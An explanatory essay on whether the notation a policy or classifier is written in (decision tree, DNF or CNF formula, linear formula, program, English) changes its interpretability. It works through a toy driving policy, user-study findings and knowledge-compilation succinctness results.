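# Does the language a model is written in change whether it counts as interpretable?

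## One policy written as a tree, a program, a formula and a paragraph

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what an automated system does and why. Researchers have not agreed on a sharper definition, but they routinely call decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque, and place linear formulas, rule lists and short programs in between. These labels depend on the form a system is written in. However, the same behaviour can usually be written in several forms. If a tree and a formula always give the same decision, it is not obvious that one can be more interpretable than the other, or what evidence would settle the question.

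A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) had a computer learn policies for simulated driving tasks and then showed them to people as trees, programs and English text. Much of the evidence on interpretability comes from classifiers, which are policies with labels in place of actions ("reject the loan" instead of "brake").

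### A driving policy in five forms

Suppose a car has three warning lights: wet road (x1), short gap to the car ahead (x2) and fog (x3). Each light is on (1) or off (0), so there are eight possible situations. The policy is to slow down if at least two lights are on and to keep speed otherwise.

As a linear formula, the policy is: slow down if x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2.

As a decision tree it has five tests and six leaves, a leaf being a point where the testing stops and an action stands:

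```
Wet road?
  yes: Short gap?
         yes: SLOW DOWN
         no:  Fog?
                yes: SLOW DOWN
                no:  KEEP SPEED
  no:  Short gap?
         yes: Fog?
                yes: SLOW DOWN
                no:  KEEP SPEED
         no:  KEEP SPEED
```

Logicians would write the policy in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins "and" clauses with "or": slow down if (wet road and short gap) or (wet road and fog) or (short gap and fog).

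As a program:

```
count = 0
if wet_road:   count = count + 1
if short_gap:  count = count + 1
if fog:        count = count + 1
if count >= 2: slow_down()
else:          keep_speed()
```

And in English: "Slow down when at least two of the three warnings are on; otherwise keep your speed."

Now suppose the road is wet and foggy but the car ahead is far away. In the formula, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which reaches the threshold, so the car slows down. In the tree, the reader answers yes, no, yes and arrives at SLOW DOWN. The DNF needs only one of its three clauses to be true, and "wet road and fog" is. The program's count goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, then rises to 2. To apply the English sentence, the reader only has to notice that two warnings are on.

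A representation language is a notation with a fixed grammar and a basic vocabulary in which people can write policies, such as trees, code or formulas. A rendering is a policy written in one such language. Two renderings are equivalent if they give the same action in every situation, and a reader can confirm that the five above are equivalent by checking all eight situations. When a rendering only approximates a system, its fidelity is the share of situations in which the two agree. Without the clause "short gap and fog", the DNF formula still gives the right action in seven of the eight situations, a fidelity of 87.5%, but the missing case might come up every morning on a road with frequent fog and heavy traffic.

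A primitive is an operation or named concept that a language provides, so the reader doesn't have to unpack it. Addition is a primitive of the linear formula. An ordinary decision tree has no addition and can only test one input at a time, so it needs five tests. An oblique tree, which tests weighted sums of several inputs, can express the same policy with a single test of whether x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. Succinctness is how small a policy can be made in a given language. Here the smallest ordinary tree has five tests and the smallest DNF formula has three clauses, a small difference that can become enormous with more inputs.

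English fits the definition of a representation language only loosely, since it has neither a fixed vocabulary nor any protection against ambiguity. If "at least" is left out, some readers will take the sentence to mean exactly two. The same policy can also be written in English either as a count of warnings or as a series of branches. "If the road is wet, check the gap; if the gap is short, slow down; if it is not, check for fog" follows the start of the decision tree. Tambwekar and colleagues produce their English in roughly this way, by passing a learned tree through sentence templates.

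### Three questions to ask of each form

The policy is small enough that a reader can use any of the forms to work out what it will do in a given situation within a few seconds. Readers of the formula or the program must check all three warnings each time. Readers of the tree need only two tests when the wet-road and short-gap warnings agree, which happens in four of the eight situations.

The forms differ in how easily a reader can find which change would alter the action. On the wet, foggy road, the sum is 2, exactly at the threshold, so a reader of the formula can see at once that switching off either active warning would return the car to normal speed, and that a short gap would make no difference. With all three warnings on, the sum is 3 and no single change is enough. The tree is slower to use because the neighbouring leaf shows only that clearing the fog would alter the action. To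 find out that a dry road would too, the reader must return to the top and follow the other branch down. DNF is convenient when the car is slowing down, because the reader looks for a change that breaks every clause that currently holds. When the car is keeping speed, the reader has to search for a clause that lacks only one condition.

The tree shows most clearly whether the policy ever ignores the fog warning. Two of its six leaves lie on branches with no fog test, so anyone can see that fog makes no difference when the other two warnings agree. In the formula, fog has the same weight as the other warnings and seems, at a glance, always to count. The reader has to work out that 1 + 1 from the other two reaches the threshold without fog, and that 0 + 0 falls short even with it. The DNF clause "wet road and short gap" shows that fog doesn't matter when both of those warnings are on, but no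 clause marks the case where both are off.

The tree loses this advantage when we ask the same question about the wet-road warning. The policy treats the three warnings alike, so the state of the road is also irrelevant when the gap and fog warnings agree. But every path through the tree starts by testing the road, so a hasty reader could conclude that the road always matters. The symmetry is plain in the formula but not in the tree, because whoever drew the tree had to choose an order for the tests. Eleven other trees of the same size express the same policy.

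This holds beyond the toy example. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues turned questions of this kind into exact computational problems about models with on/off inputs. One problem is to find the smallest number of inputs that must change to alter the output. Another is to find the smallest sufficient reason, the fewest inputs that settle the output whatever the others are. For example, a wet road and a short gap are together a sufficient reason to slow down. A third is to fix some inputs and count how many of the remaining situations give a particular output. If the fog warning is on and nothing else is known, three of the four remaining situations lead to slowing down.

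Barceló and colleagues then compared linear models with a family of diagrams that includes decision trees. A computer can find the smallest change efficiently in both. It can also find the smallest sufficient reason efficiently for linear models, but for the diagrams this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most experts believe none exists. Counting, however, is easy for the diagrams and hard for linear models. That hardness comes from unequal weights, which the driving formula does not have. So neither form is simply more interpretable, even when the reader is a computer. Barceló and colleagues measure how effort grows in the worst case, which may have little to do with a person looking at a small diagram, and they do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

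### The same information, but not the same effort

Larkin and Simon (1987), in the cognitive science paper *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways in which displays can be equivalent. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever a reader can infer easily and quickly from either is also easy and quick to infer from the other.

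Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, the 1978 essay that introduced the two terms, gives an example of how much they can differ. A rectangle is twice as wide as it is high. One line joins the midpoints of the long sides, another runs diagonally from corner to corner, and the problem is to determine whether they cross inside the rectangle. Someone who has the facts as sentences, along with the axioms of geometry, must prove a theorem. Someone who has the coordinates of the points must solve two equations (say, x = 1 and y = 1 − x/2, which meet at height ½), while someone who has a drawing can see the answer by looking at it.

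Larkin and Simon explain the drawing's advantage by dividing the work into search, recognition and inference. Facts that a reader needs together may be far apart in a list of sentences but tend to share a location in a diagram. In a geometry proof that they simulated on a computer, a typical rule required about ten facts. They estimate that finding each fact in the list means checking half of 48 entries, or about 240 checks in all. Grouping the facts at one or two places in the diagram reduces this to 24 or 48. Recognition matters at least as much, and it depends on practice, so they argue that diagrams help only people who know how to use them. They note that a person who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, although no information has been lost.

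Equivalent renderings of a policy are informationally equivalent with respect to its actions, though the tree also contains an order of tests that can't be recovered from the formula. They need not be computationally equivalent, and the three questions above suggest that these five are not. Two people can therefore agree on everything a tree and a formula do but disagree about whether they are "equally interpretable".

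Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, re-examines this work and argues that it compares displays only in combination with particular ways of using them, never on their own. A novice and an expert may use the same geometrical diagram differently, and a table can sometimes serve the same purpose as a diagram. This seems right, and it applies to policies. Somebody tracing a single situation uses the decision tree differently from somebody looking for irrelevant warnings. Readers also translate. Larkin and Simon set this aside by assuming that people solve the problem in the form they are given, but they acknowledge that a sensible way to handle a poor representation is to turn it into a better one. A person who studies the driving tree for a minute may realize that it means "two out of three" and use that rule instead of the tree.

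### What counts as understanding a policy

The most common term in this literature is simulatability, meaning how well a reader can work out from a rendering what the policy will do. It comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay that criticized papers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton also describes a person stepping through every calculation behind one prediction in reasonable time, and notes that the two ideas can differ. The first depends on the total size of the model, and the second on the work a single prediction takes. These amount to the same thing for the linear formula, since every prediction uses the whole formula, but not for trees. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests, but a reader needs only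 ten of them to find any one action, so the reader can easily trace a single prediction through a tree that is far too large to contemplate at once.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later papers do not always separate the work of reading a whole model from the work of calculating one output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of supposedly interpretable models, calls a model simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. The ten-deep tree meets only the second condition. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately, using a policy's running time to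 represent the work of finding one action and its size in bytes to represent the work of reading the whole policy.

Running time and bytes are proxies, quantities that somebody can compute without human readers and use in place of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put proxies at the bottom of a three-level scheme for evaluating claims:

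- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. For the driving policy, that might mean safety engineers looking for faults in an actual controller.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task, such as volunteers who see the tree or the formula and say what the car will do.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a proxy, such as the number of tests in the tree.

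They advise matching the claim to the evaluation. A count of tests supports a claim about size, but it supports a claim about human understanding only if earlier experiments have linked the two. They also ask how to compare a model that is sparse in one kind of unit with a model that is sparse in another. This matters a great deal for comparisons across languages, because five tests, three clauses and six lines of code are measured in different units.

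Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest tasks for human-grounded studies that closely match two of the questions above. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must give the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what would have to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task so that people predict what the model will do with an edited input, which is easier to score. Neither task covers whether the policy ever ignores a warning, which is a question about all situations at once.

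The reader in such a test is now sometimes a language model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how other language models would answer follow-up questions, with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. The predicting model's exact-match score rose by between 10 and 17 percentage points when the explanation was a stiff template quoting the most influential sentence of the source text, and by about 2 points when a second language model had rewritten the top-ranked evidence into fluent prose. Doshi-Velez and Kim had this kind of forward prediction in mind for people. Because no people took part here, the result belongs on the bottom level of their scheme until someone shows that human readers behave the same way.

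Studies that do use people measure performance and reported judgement. Performance is how many answers participants get right and how long they take. Reported judgement is how they rate their confidence, ease, satisfaction or preference. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded response time, accuracy and a five-point difficulty rating for every question. Participants gave the rating before they learned whether they had been right.

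Ratings are much easier to collect than performance measurements, but they mostly can't replace them. Hase and Bansal, with over 2,100 responses from trained undergraduates, found no sign that people's ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated but brought no clear improvement. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test results, and users said they were satisfied with placebic explanations, which only look like explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph, and varied how accurately the highlighting marked what the AI had used. Participants' self-ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group whose highlighting was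 entirely correct. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so good performance on one task does not guarantee good performance on another.

In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people saw explanations as visuals, rules or ordinary language, then rated how well they understood an AI's recommendations. The average ratings were nearly identical, at 3.9, 4.0 and 3.8. They are good evidence that the three formats felt equally clear, but rather weak evidence that people could do the same things with them.

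## Four answers to the question

Researchers in machine learning still choose trees or rules because they expect people to understand them better, even where people rate visuals, rules and prose as equally clear. People disagree about whether this choice is right, and few hold only one of the following four views. Some researchers treat certain languages as readable in themselves, while others think readability depends on who is reading and why. A third view is that the language hardly matters once renderings match in length, vocabulary and use of negation. The fourth is a more technical proposal to measure all models on one scale.

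### Some languages are readable in themselves

The clearest statement of this view comes from logic. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compare more than a dozen languages for logical formulas. They distinguish languages that "we expect humans to read and write with some ease" from target compilation languages, which are for machines. A program translates a formula into a target compilation language once, which takes some computation, so that it can then answer many questions about the formula quickly.

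Their examples of languages for people are rules of the "if this and this, then that" kind and conjunctive normal form (CNF), which joins "or" clauses with "and". In CNF, the driving policy is to slow down if (wet road or short gap) and (wet road or fog) and (short gap or fog). To count as a language for machines, a notation must allow a quick test of whether a formula guarantees a given "or" statement, such as whether the car slows down only when the road is wet or the gap is short. In DNF, a computer can check this one clause at a time, and the policy passes because each of its three clauses mentions a wet road or a short gap. Nobody knows a method that is quick for every CNF formula, and most experts believe none exists. CNF is therefore a language for people but not for machines, while the most powerful machine languages are, according to Darwiche and Marquis, unsuitable for people to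 write or interpret directly. They don't define what makes a language readable, and they present the split as an expectation rather than a finding.

In machine learning, people mostly hold the same idea out of habit. Kohler and colleagues mention a proof that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze perfectly. The researchers who proved this concluded that interpretability need not reduce performance, and they counted their policy as interpretable simply because it was a tree and not a neural network. DNF has a similar reputation for being interpretable. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, trace that reputation through robotics, where engineers have summarized a robot's controller in DNF, through classification, and through marketing, where DNF is a standard form for decision models. Temporal logic, which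 expresses requirements such as "stay below this height for the next ten seconds", is also reputed to be interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that called it interpretable but none that had tested the claim on people.

One reason for the habit is that nearly every number in a temporal-logic formula stands for something, such as a height or a time, whereas the weights in a large neural network do not. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form rather than its particular values. By that standard, the driving formula would be just as interpretable with a threshold of 3 as with a threshold of 2. However, the physicists use "form" to mean more than notation, and they add that full understanding also depends on whether people can query the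 model, see its code, read its documentation and retrain it.

The most developed argument is in Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants courts and hospitals to use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. An explanation here is a second model that imitates the opaque one. If it did so perfectly, nobody would need the original, so any explanation that has to be used alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. An explanation with 90% fidelity misleads its users 10% of the time.

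High fidelity is not enough either, because the imitation may reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may not use race at all. Rudin's alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In data from one Florida county, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain an error.

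This argument is less hostile to translation than it first appears. An equivalent rendering is never wrong about the action, so anyone could discard the original and run the rendering in its place, at which point the rendering is the model. What remains is the choice between equivalent renderings, and here Rudin relies on limits to a model's form. For logical models the aim is to minimize

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model).

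With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Size is the number of leaves in a tree, rules in a rule list or terms in a scoring system, in which the user adds up a few whole-number points. The formula works well within each type of model, but it doesn't specify how many rules are equivalent to one leaf.

Rudin defends inherently interpretable models but does not claim that any language is readable in every domain. On Rudin's account, interpretability is specific to a domain and can have no all-purpose definition. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat the tree form as one of many constraints that might suit a problem. They recommend trees and rule lists for categorical data in which many factors interact, and note that medicine and criminal justice use scoring systems because people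 can memorize them. For photographs they drop the requirement that a model use few inputs, since a model that classified a picture from a handful of pixels would hardly be interpretable.

### Readability depends on the reader and the task

Lipton argues that a large enough tree or linear model is not interpretable, and also raises an objection that applies to small models. To match a neural network's performance, a linear model often needs inputs so heavily processed that their meaning is obscure, even if the formula is short. The weights on familiar inputs can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age.

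Freitas made a related point in a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classifiers. According to Booth and colleagues, Freitas argued against judging models by size alone and recommended monotonicity constraints, which let a prediction move in only one direction as an input rises. Suppose a two-line credit rule rejects some applicants because their income is too high. A loan officer may find it more baffling than a ten-line rule that never does this, because it conflicts with what the officer already believes about income and debt, which a line count doesn't measure.

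*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines interpretability relative to a particular user. Roughly, a model is completely interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning arrives at the model's output for every possible input, and partly interpretable if it does so only for some inputs. The same model can therefore be interpretable to an engineer but not to a patient. The definition is difficult to apply directly because a model with just 30 on/off inputs has over a billion input combinations to check.

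The main source on the role of the task is cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why some studies had found that people made better decisions with graphs and others with tables. Vessey argued that the studies had set different kinds of task. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as judging whether sales are growing faster in one region than in another, while tables suit symbolic tasks, such as finding the exact sales figure for March.

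A person solving a problem builds a mental representation of it from both the display and the task. When the two call for the same mental processes, there is "no need to transform the mental representation" before solving the problem, according to Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*. When they don't match, the person has to convert one into the other, which takes time and can cause mistakes. For example, someone reading the March figure off a graph must estimate a height and turn it back into a number.

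For the driving policy, cognitive fit theory would predict that readers do best with the formula when they look for a change that would alter the action, and with the tree when they ask whether fog matters. Researchers need to make such predictions in advance, because if they decide which form "fitted" a task only after seeing which one worked better, the theory can accommodate any result.

People who agree that the reader matters disagree about how. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) argue that explaining AI "is not a one-size-fits-all problem". A banker may want numbers and a student may want a picture, and they warn that an explanation poorly suited to its reader can create a false sense of security. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarizes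 a similar view from Zhou and Danks, that engineers, users and the people a decision affects need different things from a model.

But Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, advised designers against tailoring displays to what individual managers want. They expected this to have little effect on how well or how quickly managers solve problems, and thought designers should study the tasks instead. Some recent evidence supports them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people who preferred maps of the important inputs did not perform best with those maps. The two camps can probably be reconciled by distinguishing what readers like from what they know. Readers who have never seen a logical formula are at a disadvantage with one, but a preference for pictures may not make text any harder to use.

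### The language matters little once length, vocabulary and negation are equal

Suppose people understand a tree better than a formula. The tree may also be shorter, use words instead of symbols, or avoid the word "not". Any of these differences could explain the result, even if the tree's branches had no effect.

Someone who applies a policy by hand has to look up facts, remember intermediate results and undo negations. The number of facts depends mostly on the policy's length, and recognizing them depends on its vocabulary. The DNF and CNF versions of the driving policy both have three clauses, mention every warning twice and contain no "not". They differ only in whether "and" sits inside "or" or the other way round, which seems unlikely to trouble a reader who knows both words. Negation can make a policy harder to apply even when the language stays the same. "Slow down unless at least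 two of the three warnings are off" takes more effort than "slow down when at least two of the three warnings are on", although the two sentences are equivalent and almost the same length.

Booth and colleagues come closest to defending this position. They found that subject matter, length and negated connectives affected comprehension, while logical form hardly did. Siu and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of presentation format. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) offers theoretical support for part of this position. It starts from the premises that a model and its user need a shared vocabulary with agreed meanings, and that limited mental capacity restricts how long an expression people can use. It does not infer that the choice of language is unimportant.

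The claim is narrower than it sounds because it applies only when length and vocabulary are equal. If the shortest tree for some policy is a thousand times as long as the shortest formula, nobody can compare the two at equal length, and the language matters a great deal through its effect on length. Equal vocabulary is also hard to define. A tree, a program and a formula can all easily use the word "fog", but giving them the same operations is harder, because a linear formula needs addition and a tree that can add becomes an oblique tree. If a language's primitives are part of the language, equalizing them removes part of what is being studied.

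### One scale for every language

User studies are expensive, and their results may not apply to other readers or tasks, so some researchers prefer to compute a score. Kohler and colleagues, for example, translate every policy into the same plain style of program and measure the result, because differences in software could otherwise hide the differences between policies.

A person can do this by hand for the driving policy. If every test, addition or comparison counts as one step, the formula takes three steps in every situation, because it needs two additions and a comparison. The tree takes two steps in half of the situations and three in the rest, an average of 2.5. However, the whole tree contains five tests, while the whole formula contains only three operations. By the same measure, then, the tree is quicker to follow on average, but the formula is quicker to read in full. This comparison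 is weak because it assumes that an addition is as hard as a test. If an addition takes a person twice the effort, the formula takes five steps instead of three.

The other method, from Barceló and colleagues, leaves each model in its own language and ranks classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer a given question about them. This lets mathematicians prove or refute folklore about interpretability. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the approach to models that combine the outputs of several smaller ones. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes a different formal test, based on transformations that preserve structure. The aim is to verify mathematically how far a model meets the definition of interpretability.

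Without a common scale, researchers tend to apply different standards to different model families. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for instance, caps the depth of ordinary decision trees so that a person can trace them, but credits linear models with decomposability, meaning a person can examine each weight separately. Both standards are sensible, but they provide no way to judge whether a tree five tests deep is more interpretable than a formula with ten weights.

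### Where the answers agree and where they conflict

The belief in readable languages is compatible with cognitive fit as long as most readers have had similar schooling and want to do similar things. "Trees are readable" may then be a fair shorthand for "most people find trees readable for most purposes". The two views conflict if a change of task reverses which language people find more readable. Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to choose a machine language by task, listing the questions the system must answer quickly and then picking the most succinct language that allows it. People are slower and more forgetful than computers, so they probably need similar advice.

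Cognitive fit theory conflicts with the view that language matters little when length is equal. According to the theory, a mismatch between form and task makes the reader do extra mental work, even if the renderings are equally long and use the same words. The opposing view allows at most a small effect. A single experiment with two matched renderings and two tasks could provide evidence against either view.

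People who think the language matters little have good reason to favor translating models into a common language, since little would be lost. They have less reason to measure interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model. DNF and CNF formulas can be equally long, yet computers can quickly answer some questions about DNF that appear intractable for CNF. Either people differ from computers in this respect, or the language matters. Booth and colleagues took the first view and concluded that what makes a formula tractable for a machine neither helps nor hinders a person.

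Translation into a common language conflicts with cognitive fit, because it removes the layout and grouping that may have suited a rendering to its task. The method also relies on a fairly literal translation, which turns the driving tree into nested "if" statements and the formula into a sum, so they receive different scores. A translator that always found the smallest program for a given behaviour would turn both into the same program. All equivalent renderings would then score the same, which would remove the question of which is more interpretable without answering it. A score from this method therefore depends on the rendering and the translator as well as the policy.

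### Five questions that evidence could answer

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Does translation preserve size? Mathematicians can settle this by proof. If the smallest rendering of a policy is always about as small in one language as in another, length gives no reason to prefer either. If some policies grow explosively in translation, the languages differ in a way that matters even to readers who are indifferent to notation.
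- Do readers perform differently with equivalent renderings? If one language wins on every task and with every kind of reader, it has a good claim to be readable in itself. If the winner changes with the task or with the reader's training, that supports cognitive fit.
- Is the language the cause of the difference? An experimenter would have to match the renderings for length, wording, negation, layout and the reader's practice. If the gap closes, the language was getting credit for something else.
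- Do the primitives do the work? Giving a tree the power to add, or taking addition away from a program, would show whether the advantage belongs to the tree and the program or to the operations that happen to come with them.
- Is any yardstick neutral? A neutral score should give the same ranking when researchers change the common language, the cost of an addition or the question they put to the model, and it should agree with how well people actually do. If the tree beats the formula at one price for addition and loses at another, whoever set the price has decided the result.

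## What translation does to the size of a policy

How much a policy grows in translation depends heavily on the policy and on the pair of languages. Some translations barely lengthen a policy, while others make it too long to print. The three-light driving policy is too small to show this difference, because every version of it fits on a few lines, but a policy with nine lights is large enough.

### Nine warning lights

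Suppose the car slows down when at least five of nine lights are on. The linear formula hardly grows: x1 + x2 + ... + x9 ≥ 5.

The DNF formula goes from three clauses to 126. When exactly five lights are on, some clause must hold. That clause must require all five of those lights to be on, because if it left one out, it would still hold after that light went off, and the car would slow down with only four lights on. It can't require any of the other lights to be on, because they are off. So every group of five lights needs its own clause, and there are 9!/(5! × 4!) = 126 such groups.

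The decision tree needs 252 leaves. A path through the tree can stop as soon as the reader has found five lights on or five lights off. A path that stops at the fifth "on" light has passed zero to four "off" lights, which can come in any order among the first four "on" lights. That gives 1 + 5 + 15 + 35 + 70 = 126 paths. Another 126 stop at the fifth "off" light. Testing the lights in a different order doesn't reduce the number of leaves, since every light counts equally in the policy.

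A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. All the points in the tree where the reader has seen two lights on and one off lead to identical subtrees, so the diagram keeps a single copy. A reader who is still undecided has seen zero to four lights on and zero to four off. There are 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so the diagram has 25 tests.

Suppose the car now slows down when an odd number of lights are on. This rule, called parity, is unrealistic for driving, but engineers use it to catch errors in transmitted data. Switching any one light changes whether the count is odd or even, so no path in the tree can stop before the ninth test, and the tree has 2⁹ = 512 leaves. For the same reason, every DNF clause must mention all nine lights. Each clause therefore covers only one combination of lights, and the formula needs 256 clauses, one for each combination with an odd number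 of lights on. The diagram needs only 17 nodes, one for the first light and two for each of the other eight, because it tracks only whether the count so far is odd or even.

No linear formula with a single threshold can express parity. Suppose one existed, with weights w1 to w9 and threshold t. With every light off, the sum is 0 and the car keeps its speed, so t must be greater than 0. With only the first light on, the car slows down, so w1 ≥ t, and likewise w2 ≥ t. With both on, the sum is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the formula slows the car down, even though two is even and the car should keep its speed.

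A programmer can write either policy in one line. The first is `sum(lights) >= 5` and the second is `sum(lights) % 2 == 1`, where `% 2` gives the remainder after division by two. The same derivations give the sizes for 21 lights:

| Rendering | At least 5 of 9 | Odd number of 9 | At least 11 of 21 | Odd number of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 1 | impossible | 1 | impossible |
| Program (lines) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
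| Decision diagram (tests) | 25 | 17 | 121 | 41 |
| DNF (clauses) | 126 | 256 | 352,716 | 1,048,576 |
| Decision tree (leaves) | 252 | 512 | 705,432 | 2,097,152 |

People who call trees interpretable presumably don't mean trees with 700,000 leaves. The table doesn't show that trees are a bad language in general, because both policies depend only on a count, and an ordinary tree has no way to count. A policy with a few exceptions for particular circumstances may be much shorter as a tree than as a weighted sum, if a weighted sum can express it at all.

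### The knowledge compilation map

Darwiche and Marquis, who separated logical languages for people from logical languages for machines, also compared how succinct these languages are. They call language A at least as succinct as language B if there is a polynomial p such that every formula of size s in B has an equivalent in A of size at most p(s). A translation that turns 30 symbols into 900 is allowed, since 900 is 30 squared, although a reader would certainly notice the difference. Only gaps that outgrow every polynomial count, such as the gap between trees and diagrams in the table above. The definition also requires only that a short equivalent exists, not that anyone can find it quickly.

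Their languages are all special cases of one broad language, in which "and" and "or" may be nested to any depth and "not" applies only to single inputs. Adding restrictions one at a time produces a ladder:

- In decomposable formulas (DNNF), the parts of an "and" share no inputs.
- In deterministic ones (d-DNNF), the alternatives of an "or" also can't hold together.
- A free decision diagram tests one input at a time and never tests the same input twice on a path.
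- An ordered decision diagram also tests the inputs in the same order on every path.
- The last language is a plain list of every situation in which the policy acts. For "at least 5 of 9", the list has 256 entries.

Each language on the ladder is strictly more succinct than the one after it. In 2002, some of these gaps had been proved only under an unproved but widely believed assumption about computation. In *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2016) proved that the gap between the first two languages is exponential. Their proof relates the size of a formula to how much information parties must exchange when each sees only part of the input.

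DNF and CNF are not on this ladder, and neither is always more succinct than the other. Suppose a car has 20 pairs of sensors and slows down if both sensors in any pair are on. In DNF this takes 20 clauses, one for each pair. A CNF formula must rule out every case where the car keeps its speed, which happens when at least one sensor in every pair is off. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose one sensor from each pair, and each needs its own clause, so the CNF formula has 1,048,576 clauses. Swapping "and" and "or" gives a policy that takes 20 clauses in CNF and 1,048,576 in DNF.

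The length of a manual for the same policy can depend on which action the reader asks about. A manual that lists when to slow down has 20 entries, but one in the same format that lists when to keep speed has over a million. A decision diagram stays the same size, because the writer only has to swap the two actions at the end.

The size of a diagram also depends on the order of its tests. If the diagram tests the sensors pair by pair, it needs 40 tests. If it tests one sensor from every pair first and their partners afterwards, it needs a separate branch for each combination of the first 20 readings, which takes over a million tests. A reader who sees only the second diagram might conclude that the policy is hopelessly complicated, when the diagram's size comes from the order of the tests.

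Besides comparing the languages by size, Darwiche and Marquis recorded which questions a computer can answer quickly in each one, where "quickly" means in time that grows as a polynomial in the formula's size. Here are five of their questions for the driving policies. "No" means no quick method exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

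| Question | DNF | CNF | Free diagram | Ordered diagram, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the car ever slow down? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Does it always slow down? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Do these particular lights guarantee that it slows down? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| In how many situations does it slow down? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Do two renderings agree everywhere? | no | no | unknown | yes |

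You can easily check whether a DNF policy ever slows the car, because one clause that doesn't contradict itself is enough. Counting the situations where it does is hard because the clauses overlap. When all nine lights are on, all 126 clauses of "at least 5 of 9" hold, so adding up the clauses' separate counts would include that situation 126 times. The branches of a diagram never overlap, so a computer can count each branch from the bottom up and add the results. For the last question, there is a fast randomized test for free diagrams, but nobody has found a fast test that doesn't use randomness.

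Adding restrictions to a language usually makes more questions easy to answer, but it also makes representations larger. But Darwiche and Marquis found that DNF, a restricted form of DNNF, is less succinct than DNNF and allows quick answers to no more of the questions they considered. If there is a reason to prefer DNF, it must be that people find it easier to read, which only experiments with people can show.

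*On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) provides a similar map for machine learning, showing which kinds of classifier have exact translations of polynomial size into which others. The practical aim was to reuse explanation algorithms. If one kind of model has such a translation into another, any algorithm that explains the second can also be used to explain the first.

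They used the "at least half" policy to compare single trees with random forests, which are sets of trees that vote. For nine lights, a forest of nine trees is enough. Each tree tests one light and votes +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, and the car slows down if the total is positive. The forest has 18 leaves, compared with 252 for the single tree. So a model usually called opaque can be much shorter than an equivalent model usually called interpretable.

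Boosted trees, whose votes carry weights, are in turn exponentially more succinct than forests. A forest can imitate a tree with a weight of one million by including a million copies of it, whereas writing the weight takes only 20 binary digits. De Colnet and Marquis point out that this gap depends on how the weights are written. If they were written as tally marks, the two kinds of model would be equally succinct.

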